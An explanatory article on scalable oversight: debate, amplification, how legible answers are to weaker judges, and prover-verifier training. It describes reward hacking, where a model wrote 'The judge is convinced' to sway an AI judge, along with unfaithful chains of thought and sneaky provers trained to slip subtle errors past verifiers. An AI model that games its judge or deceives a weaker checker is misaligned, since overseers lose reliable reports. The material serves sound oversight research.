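# Can a weaker judge follow the argument? Legibility and easy-to-hard generalisation in debate and amplification

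## What are debate and amplification meant to do for a judge who cannot check the answer?

Debate and amplification are methods for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer or check alone. In debate, two AI models argue against each other before a judge, who picks the winner. The judge may be a person, or a less capable model that stands in for one. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI models and combines the results. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018. They are part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

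Developers need such procedures because they train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely, which requires a source of scores. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the scores can come from. For a board game, a program can apply the rules and report who won. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or judge an attempt. For designing a city's transit system, a person can do neither reliably, and waiting to see how the system turns out would yield new data only after a ten-year delay. For tasks of this last kind, developers usually score something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at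 New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

### Training on a judge's verdicts

The established way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. Developers train a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between its answers, and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give the standard formula for fitting the reward model. If answers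 A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance. The fitting procedure chooses the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable. The formula has no term for truth, so if annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the fluent answer gets the higher reward and training pushes the model towards it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which, as Liu and colleagues explain, discourages it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward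 model. The penalty limits the damage when annotators misjudge an answer, but it does not help them tell which answer is true.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human annotator with an AI model. The AI company Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two answers against a written principle and its choices replace human preferences. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Bias is the more serious problem for a supervisor because random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, while systematic errors do not. A model can also learn to exploit systematic errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model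 trained against an AI judge began adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge's opinion with a program. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it earns a reward of 1 if its final number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution on inputs whose correct outputs are known. This works only where somebody can write the check, and even then the check may not capture the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against treating "verifiable" as "un-gameable". In its example, search questions are scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so the wrong stretch of text can still earn reward. Developers have extended RLVR to open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. But an AI model usually does the marking, so the reward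 again depends on a judge that can make errors.

For some questions, nobody can write a check for the answer and annotators' verdicts are unreliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a central challenge of scalable oversight as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised.

### Borrowing the models' abilities

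OpenAI's 2018 post announcing debate, *AI safety via debate*, illustrates the idea with a question about the best place to go on holiday. An AI system named Alice recommends Alaska. The person who asked can hardly assess this answer, since there might be a better place that nobody has mentioned. A second system, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds convincing because it is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time, a flaw the person hadn't thought of. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed from comparing every destination in the world to comparing two, and then to how quickly a passport can arrive. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

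*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper behind the post, sets out the rules. Both models see the question and each gives an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner in a zero-sum game. A debater who abandons a line of argument concedes it. If Alice had responded to the suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient objection to Alaska. The judge therefore hears only one of the enormous number of lines of argument that bear on the question. The hope is that two strong opponents will have steered it to the point on which the answer depends. The debates can take place during training, and afterwards a user may take the model's opening answer without a debate.

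The debate proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which an idealised judge can use debate to settle questions far beyond those it could check directly, but they treat whether the claim holds for real judges as a question for experiments.

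Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate became a variant of amplification, his colleague Paul Christiano's earlier scheme for breaking questions into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses defending a computer network as its example. A person who could not judge a whole security plan can still divide the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. They can keep dividing until the pieces are small enough to handle unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The model first learns to answer these small questions. The person then combines answers from copies of the model to answer slightly larger questions, and the model learns to answer those directly. With each repetition the model can handle larger questions, while the person still only splits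 questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a debater with a position to defend answers it.

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to test whether debate's second model contributes anything. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than chance. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case variant of RLHF, since a model trained by RLHF might be right much more than half the time. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose itself, as it would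 in ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

### Hard to solve, hard to check, hard for this judge

Both protocols assume that a question can be hard as a whole but have parts that the judge finds easy. How plausible this is depends on what "hard" means, and the word has at least three senses that are easy to confuse in discussions of oversight.

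Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Somebody looking for two primes whose product is 8,633 could try the primes in order, and would fail 23 times before reaching 89, which divides 8,633 to give 97. Somebody who is given the answer "89 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. If the number had six hundred digits and two large prime factors, no publicly known method on ordinary computers could find them in a reasonable time, but a computer could multiply them at once. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a similar case from logic, which asks whether any setting of the true-or-false variables in a long formula makes the formula true. Finding such a setting may require a vast search, but an AI system that has found one can prove its answer by showing it.

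A question may also be hard to check. Suppose the AI system's answer about the formula is "no". It then has no setting to show the judge, and nobody knows a general way to prove such an answer briefly. The recommendation of Alaska raises the same problem, because "no better destination exists" is a claim about every destination. But a single counterexample would refute that claim, so an opponent can help by proposing one. A judge who cannot survey all destinations may well be able to compare Alaska with Bali.

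Irving and colleagues order tasks by how hard they are for people to demonstrate or judge. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can tell a good one from a bad one. In harder tasks, a person can't judge the result even after an explanation because its flaws are too subtle, so they need a system to point them out. That system may also be wrong, so its claims need a reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a question the person can decide.

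Finally, a question may be hard only for the judge at hand. Michael and colleagues ran experiments with questions about science fiction stories that averaged some 27,700 characters. Annotators who could read a story without a time limit had all answered its question correctly, while most of those who had only 45 seconds with the text had got it wrong. The judges saw none of the story except short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story in each round. A patient reader would not find these questions hard to solve or check, but the judges faced an information gap because the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. A judge can instead face a capability gap, seeing everything the debaters see but reasoning less well. If debate helps a judge with an information gap, that is only weak evidence that it would help one with a capability gap.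 Irving made much the same point to Quanta Magazine when he asked in what respect the debaters know more, and noted that the answer would differ for a task such as wiring a house.

Judges with similar accuracy may differ in how much debate helps them. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI models judged questions about scientific and technological discoveries, and both began at about 85 per cent accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79 per cent afterwards. Although the fall could be chance (p = 0.068), the results do not support using accuracy alone to predict how much an argument will help a judge.

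### Where the judge still has to be right

Debate and amplification both keep the judge, but they are meant to replace a verdict the judge cannot give with one it can. This requires two assumptions.

Debate and amplification assume legibility, which means, roughly, that the judge can tell from an answer and its argument whether the answer is right, even when someone is trying to fool it. They also assume that the judge's skill on easy questions carries over to hard ones, an instance of easy-to-hard generalisation. Developers need the second assumption because they can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, and must extrapolate to the questions for which they most want a judge.

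We can separate the assumptions by imagining that the judge reads every argument as well as it reads arguments on easy questions. If the judge would still go wrong, the argument is at fault. Michael and colleagues examined judges' mistakes in consultancies with human experts and found that the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of them, which looks like a fault of this kind. A judge who weighs quotations well can still fail if nobody quotes the decisive sentence. Such a judge needs an opponent who quotes that sentence, and would gain little from more practice on easy questions.

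The reverse case is easiest to see with a trained verifier, a model that developers have taught to accept or reject answers. Suppose they train it on school exercises whose correct answers are nearly always whole numbers. It may learn to accept whole numbers and reject fractions, and it would still score very well on such exercises. A verifier that has learned this rule will reject a correct solution to a longer problem whose answer is 17/23, even if every line is as simple as a line in the exercises and the argument contains everything needed. The remedy is to change the verifier's training, because improving the argument would not correct its tendency to reject fractions.

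OpenAI acknowledged that human judges might not be smart enough to judge well, even after the debaters had narrowed a dispute to its simplest facts, or might be biased and believe whatever they want to believe. Irving and colleagues also worry that a person could check each step of a long debate in isolation and still be unable to follow the whole. If a judge follows any one step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get through a five-step argument without error 95 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step argument only 37 per cent of the time. The individual steps are equally legible in both cases, but the judge's record on five-step arguments would greatly overstate its reliability on the longer ones. Debate is supposed to spare the judge most of those steps by isolating the one in dispute, so it relies heavily on the debaters finding that step.

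Both kinds of failure lower the judge's accuracy on hard questions. An experimenter who sees accuracy fall therefore has to look at what the judge was shown, and at how it handles the same kind of argument on easier questions, before deciding whether to change the argument or the judge.

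## What makes an answer legible to a weaker judge, and how is that measured?

Whether an argument is legible depends on what the judge does with right answers and with wrong ones, so a definition has to cover both. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define it for a verifier and a prover, a model that writes a solution for the verifier to check. Write π(x) for the prover's solution to problem x. Let c equal 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let v equal 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if the verifier rejects it. The ideal case has two conditions:

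- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ in the same family of models as π, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. No such prover can slip a wrong solution past the verifier.

A verifier needs to both accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. It could do either one perfectly by giving every solution the same verdict, but that verdict would give us no information about the solution.

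No real model or person meets the exact conditions, because a single misread line would violate them. Kirchner and colleagues therefore use a relaxed version. The prover should usually be right when it is trying to help, and the verifier should accept most of its right solutions. The verifier should also accept few wrong solutions, even when a prover has had some training in fooling it. They set no threshold for "most" or "few", so legibility is a matter of degree. They also grant that the definition may not capture everything people mean by legibility.

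### Legible to whom, and against whom

Whether an answer is legible depends on the judge and the judge's resources, so a claim of legibility is incomplete unless it specifies both. For example, a mathematician with an hour may be able to follow a page of algebra that a ten-year-old, or the same mathematician with only 45 seconds, could not.

Measuring legibility also requires specifying the possible deceivers. Kirchner and colleagues consider only deceivers from the prover's own model family, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. That is reasonable for a developer who will collect answers only from that family, but a verifier that passes this test might still fail against a stronger successor. Researchers can't try every deceiver in a family, so in practice they measure the false positive rate against the attacks they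 thought of.

How often a weaker judge accepts wrong answers can vary a good deal with the source of those answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes simulations in which one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended answers to 198 graduate-level science questions (the GPQA Diamond set) and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged them. When Sonnet tried to answer correctly, it began with a wrong answer 47 times, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers unchanged, or 15 per cent. The researchers then gave Sonnet the correct answers and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198, or 6 per cent. When they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9 per cent, though the difference between the two deceptive conditions could easily be chance. Haiku may have accepted honest mistakes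 more often because they came from the questions Sonnet found hard, while the deliberately wrong answers covered the whole set. Whatever the reason, a test using only deliberately wrong answers would have understated how often Haiku accepted honest mistakes.

### Explanations, readable text and persuasion

Legibility is whether a judge can check an answer. It is easy to confuse with explainability, which concerns how a model reached its output. Someone can check the prime factors of 8,633 without knowing how the model found them. A record of every calculation inside the model would fully explain a wrong answer, but could be far too long for anyone to find the mistake.

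Faithfulness is a narrower property. A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered "Yes" to both and wrote a coherent-looking argument each time. This suggests that something other than the written comparison determined the answers. But a judge who can look up the sizes of X and Y can catch the wrong answer anyway, so an unfaithful argument may still be legible. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, goes further and argues that establishing faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, even for people who read a chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. It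 argues that they should instead ask how much the text lets them detect.

Readers can also miss an error in text that is easy to follow. Kirchner and colleagues print a wrong solution to a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly and explains in plain English that nobody can buy part of a gallon. But it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

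Persuasiveness is how likely an answer is to be accepted, whether or not it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. If an argument style raises a judge's acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by thirty percentage points, it is more persuasive but doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

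### Checking a claim without seeing inside the model

If legibility requires neither an explanation of the model's workings nor a faithful account of its reasoning, a judge needs another reason to accept an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes "verifiability without transparency", in which a person tests consequences of the claim, or steps in an argument for it, without looking at the model's internal state.

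Its main example is a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser first writes a complete list of requirements, such as that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule violates at least one, each draw selects a violated requirement with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model writes. A schedule with a conflict therefore passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J.

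People make mistakes, so the analysis adds a second number. If the organiser performs a check correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a conflicting schedule passes is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.991. The organiser would have to see more than 300 checks in a row pass before the chance of accepting a bad schedule fell to 5 per cent. Such a long review also weakens completeness, because every check is another chance for the organiser to reject a good schedule by mistake. Over 300 checks at 90 per cent reliability, the guaranteed chance that a good schedule will survive is close to zero.

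Better checks can restore both properties. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, is C. A person could redo the whole multiplication, or use a shortcut devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. The paper compares the two methods under the same total effort, using rates of human error invented for illustration. Redoing the multiplication would let a wrong product through up to 6.2 per cent of the time. Five of the short tests would lower that limit to 3.3 per cent, while accepting a right product at least 91 per cent of the time. The short tests therefore make the same claim more legible to the same person. No human took part in the research, so it is unknown whether people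 can carry out such checks this reliably.

Many questions also offer no complete list to draw from and no algebraic shortcut. For these, researchers have to measure legibility by experiment.

### Timing human checkers

The most direct way to measure legibility is to show people solutions and record how often they judge them correctly and how long they take. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors solutions to grade-school maths problems and up to 45 seconds to judge each one. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each model, so nobody could score well by approving everything. Contractors received no feedback on whether their verdicts were correct. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

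This measure showed a decline in legibility that the model's test scores did not reflect. As the researchers trained a model purely for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had reliably told right from wrong in the original model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

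The wrong solutions in the main experiment were failed attempts by models that were not trying to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues tested deliberately deceptive solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw solutions from successive stages of training in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or grown tired. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed, and it is weak evidence about soundness, the half of the definition that concerns deception.

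### Asking a model to rate the text

Because human judgements are slow to collect, some researchers ask a language model for a rating instead. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user could follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output). To test the rater, they rewrote good examples in codes or invented languages, which cut the legibility score to half the maximum or less. Deleting steps lowered the coverage score. They then used the rater to score five models' correct answers to difficult questions. Average legibility ranged from 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the maximum, and average coverage from 95 to 99 per cent.

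These scores measure readability. Emmons and colleagues state that a chain of thought can be confused or follow wrong paths and still earn full marks for legibility. They rated only correct answers, so the scores also don't measure whether a reader would spot a wrong answer. They present the method as a low-effort way to notice when a change in training makes models harder to read, and as a complement to tests against models that try to evade detection.

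In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond and found that several wrote nearly unintelligible passages in their reasoning before returning to clear prose in the final answer. One chemistry solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contains the words "sending guilty ethan Benzyne". Legibility was worse on harder questions. Jose also drew 100 solutions to each question from another model, QwQ, and found almost no correlation between how legible a solution was and whether it was right (r = 0.061 on average), so a judge would have gained almost nothing by trusting QwQ's more legible chains of thought.

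It is unclear how bad the problem is. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports rerunning Jose's code for DeepSeek-R1 with only the hosting company changed. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test 29.4 per cent of examples scored above 7, while none scored above 5 in the rerun. Some of the illegibility Jose measured may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model. Emmons and colleagues had scored the same model at 99 per cent for legibility, though on a different set of questions and only for its correct answers.

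### Letting a weak model finish the work

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning instead of relying on a rater's opinion. They take the reasoning of a strong model that solved a problem, cut it off partway and ask a weak model to finish. If the reasoning sets out its steps thoroughly, the weak model should reach the answer from an incomplete version. They call this property transfer utility.

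The calculation uses a grid X of fifty points, at 2, 4 and so on up to 100 per cent of the reasoning. Let μ(x) be the weak models' average accuracy when they have seen the first x per cent. First-order transfer utility is the average of this accuracy over the grid:

FOTU = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x).

A model could score well on this by announcing the answer in its opening line. The researchers therefore also look at when the weak model first succeeds. Let h(x) be the share of solutions for which this happens at point x, leaving out those it never gets right. Second-order transfer utility is

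SOTU = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|,

averaged over the weak models. It equals 1 if the first successes are spread evenly along the reasoning and 0 if they all fall at the same point.

Suppose that accuracy is measured at only four points, the end of each quarter of the text, and that a weak model keeps an answer once it has found it. If the weak model solves a new quarter of the problems at each point, its accuracy rises through 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, so FOTU is 62.5 per cent and SOTU is 1. If the strong model states the answer at the start, accuracy is 100 per cent throughout, so FOTU is 100 per cent but SOTU is 0. If the decisive step comes only at the end, FOTU is 25 per cent and SOTU is also 0.

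Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. The problems came from three datasets: 5,000 competition maths problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, did the finishing. The researchers computed transfer utility only on problems that all the strong models had solved, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the hardest problems, where a judge most needs help. This selection of their results shows how loosely the measures are related:

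| Model | Accuracy | FOTU rank (of 12) | SOTU rank (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 |

The most accurate model was nearly the worst at helping weaker ones. Accuracy and FOTU had a rank correlation of −0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1, and controlling for length barely changed it. The researchers conclude that current training favours reasoning that works for strong models but that weak ones find hard to follow. Their evidence is suggestive at best. Their confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 is far too narrow for a comparison of only 12 models, and a rank correlation calculated from the models' overall positions is only about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy and first on FOTU, shows that a model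 can do well on both.

The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers changed the weak model or the dataset, and when they removed every excerpt in which the right answer had already appeared. Longer reasoning tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but length did not fully explain the ranking.

### Does transfer utility help a judge find mistakes?

Finishing a correct solution is different from judging one that may be wrong, because a weak model might follow a misleading argument to a false conclusion as easily as a good one to the truth. Roytburg and colleagues therefore had weak models act as monitors and decide whether complete solutions were right. Some of the wrong solutions were natural failures on problems that most of the strong models got wrong. For the others, a larger model inserted a wrong answer halfway through and edited what followed to match.

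On the maths problems, monitors did better with models that had high transfer utility. The monitor's precision, the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, had a correlation with FOTU of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Controlling for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48. Recall, the share of wrong solutions that the monitor flagged, also rose with FOTU.

On the logic puzzles with inserted errors, FOTU still predicted the monitor's precision (0.82) but had no clear relation to its recall (−0.32, which could be chance). Low precision means the monitor is flagging correct solutions, a failure of completeness, while low recall means it is missing wrong ones, a failure of soundness. More transferable reasoning thus went with fewer false alarms on these puzzles, but not with more errors caught.

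On the science questions, even the link with precision disappeared. With inserted errors, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a monitor can recheck a line of algebra from the text alone, but not a claim about chemistry. If so, writing out more steps will not make an answer legible to a judge who lacks the relevant facts.

Like the ratings by Emmons and colleagues, transfer utility was not tested against an adversary trained to deceive the monitor. The researchers also did not test people, and they stress that the link between transfer utility and monitoring is a correlation, so training models to score higher might not make them easier to check.

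### Why the same judge becomes less trustworthy on harder tasks

How far to trust a judge's approval depends on how often the model is right, as well as on the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the judge accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If the model gets only 20 of 100 harder questions right and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 18 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so only 36 per cent of the accepted answers are right.

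In general, if a share b of the answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers at rate A and wrong answers at rate F, then

share of accepted answers that are right = bA / (bA + (1 − b)F).

If fewer than about 31 per cent of the answers are right, most of the answers this judge approves will be wrong. For its approval to be as reliable on the hard questions as on the easier ones, its false positive rate would have to fall from 40 per cent to under 7 per cent.

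Testing judges on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as is usual, can hide this problem. The lenient judge in the example would score 75 per cent on such a test. A stricter judge who accepted 60 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones would also score 75 per cent. But on the hard questions the stricter judge would accept 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 60 per cent of its approvals would be right, against 36 per cent for the lenient judge. Reporting only overall accuracy leaves out the share of approvals that are right, which matters most when right answers are rare.

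In the simulations with Sonnet and Haiku, Sonnet was right less often on the harder questions, and Haiku was also worse at judging its answers. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet's initial answer was right for 151 of 198 questions. Haiku accepted 101 of those right answers and 7 of the 47 wrong ones, so 94 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, Sonnet's initial answer was right only 96 times. If Haiku had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about 51 per cent of the answers it accepted would have been right. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that it accepted 24 of the 96 right answers and 134 of the 417 wrong ones, so only 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were right.

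## Can a model be trained to give answers that a weaker model can check?

A more capable model's answers can be harder to check even if nobody has trained it to deceive. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had five models of varying capability summarise an aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and asked people to find flaws in the summaries. People found flaws in more than 85 per cent of the weakest models' summaries, but in less than 70 per cent of the best models'.

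Part of that rise presumably reflects better summaries, but the remaining flaws were also harder to point out. Even among summaries in which a person had found a flaw, models' critiques were helpful less often when a more capable model had written the summary. People working alone also missed many flaws. They criticised 54 per cent of the best model's summaries of longer texts, compared with 78 per cent when they could read eight critiques by the same model. In another test, some workers wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, which other workers found 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques.

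As the models became more capable, their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. This is encouraging for oversight, but the models' written critiques lagged behind their yes-or-no judgements of whether a summary had a flaw, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. A model may therefore detect a problem without explaining it to the judge. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the critiques would keep pace with the answers if both were trained with reinforcement learning.

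Roytburg and colleagues' recent comparison of two OpenAI models fits the older finding. They had a small model look for wrong solutions to competition maths problems. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1, was 0.63 for solutions from GPT-OSS-20B and 0.47 for those from the larger and more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The models made these mistakes naturally, so differences in problem difficulty may explain some of the gap.

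If models' answers don't become easier to check as the models improve, developers can try to train models to give answers that are. The main method is the prover-verifier game, in which developers train a verifier to judge answers while training a stronger prover to write answers that the verifier accepts.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the correct answer. When the correct answer is yes, both gain from good evidence. When it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier, which gives the verifier practice against deception.

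Whether this teaches the verifier to check evidence depends on which model chooses its strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to its messages and use any information in them to answer "no" when that is right. Anil and colleagues prove that the prover then does best by sending messages that carry no information. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying the truth in noise. Another failure occurs if the verifier sees the particular question before choosing its strategy. If the answer is yes, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" without learning to check anything.

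The game works as intended if the verifier first commits to one rule for all questions and the prover then responds to it. If the rule accepts only sound evidence, the prover can do no better than to supply sound evidence when it exists.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images of red and blue squares, each containing a plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular colour but could see only part of the image, so the prover sent it coordinates. When the image had no plus of that colour, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier learned to reject it.

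High accuracy during training could have meant only that the verifier had learned to recognise the prover's habits. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. When they tuned the messages directly to fool it, it rejected 99 per cent of false claims. A verifier that had trained with a prover who always helped rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. But a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero, so they are presumably specificity, the term used in the accompanying text.)

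### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. They call the procedure checkability training. They knew the right answer to every problem, and they trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other.

Each round begins with the verifier. It reads right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to give the right ones higher scores. If V is the verifier's score, training minimises

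−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)) + λV²,

averaged over many pairs of solutions, where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but the description makes the intended direction clear.) If the right solution scores 1.2 and the wrong one 0.2, then σ is 0.73 and the first term is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, σ falls to 0.27 and the term rises to 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the correct order. The second term, in which λ is a small constant, keeps scores close to zero. Without it, the verifier could add any amount to all its scores for a problem at no cost.

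The first term is the formula that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with correctness in place of human preference.

The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover, a single model whose prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It should write a solution that convinces the verifier in both roles, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. In the sneaky prompt, the researchers present the task as a study aid, ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and warn the model that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

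To calculate the reward, the researchers take a batch of solutions to one problem and subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average earns −1, whatever its role and whether or not it is right. A solution above the average earns the difference as a reward if it fits the role, and the same amount as a penalty if it does not. The table applies this rule to four solutions with made-up scores that average 1, as if the same batch had come up in both roles:

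| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 2.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than an incorrect but convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of fitting the role. They had also tried a reward equal to the verifier's score for any solution that fitted the role and −2 for any that didn't. Under that reward, the sneaky prover learned quickly to be wrong but only slowly to be convincing, and the number of training steps it needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round.

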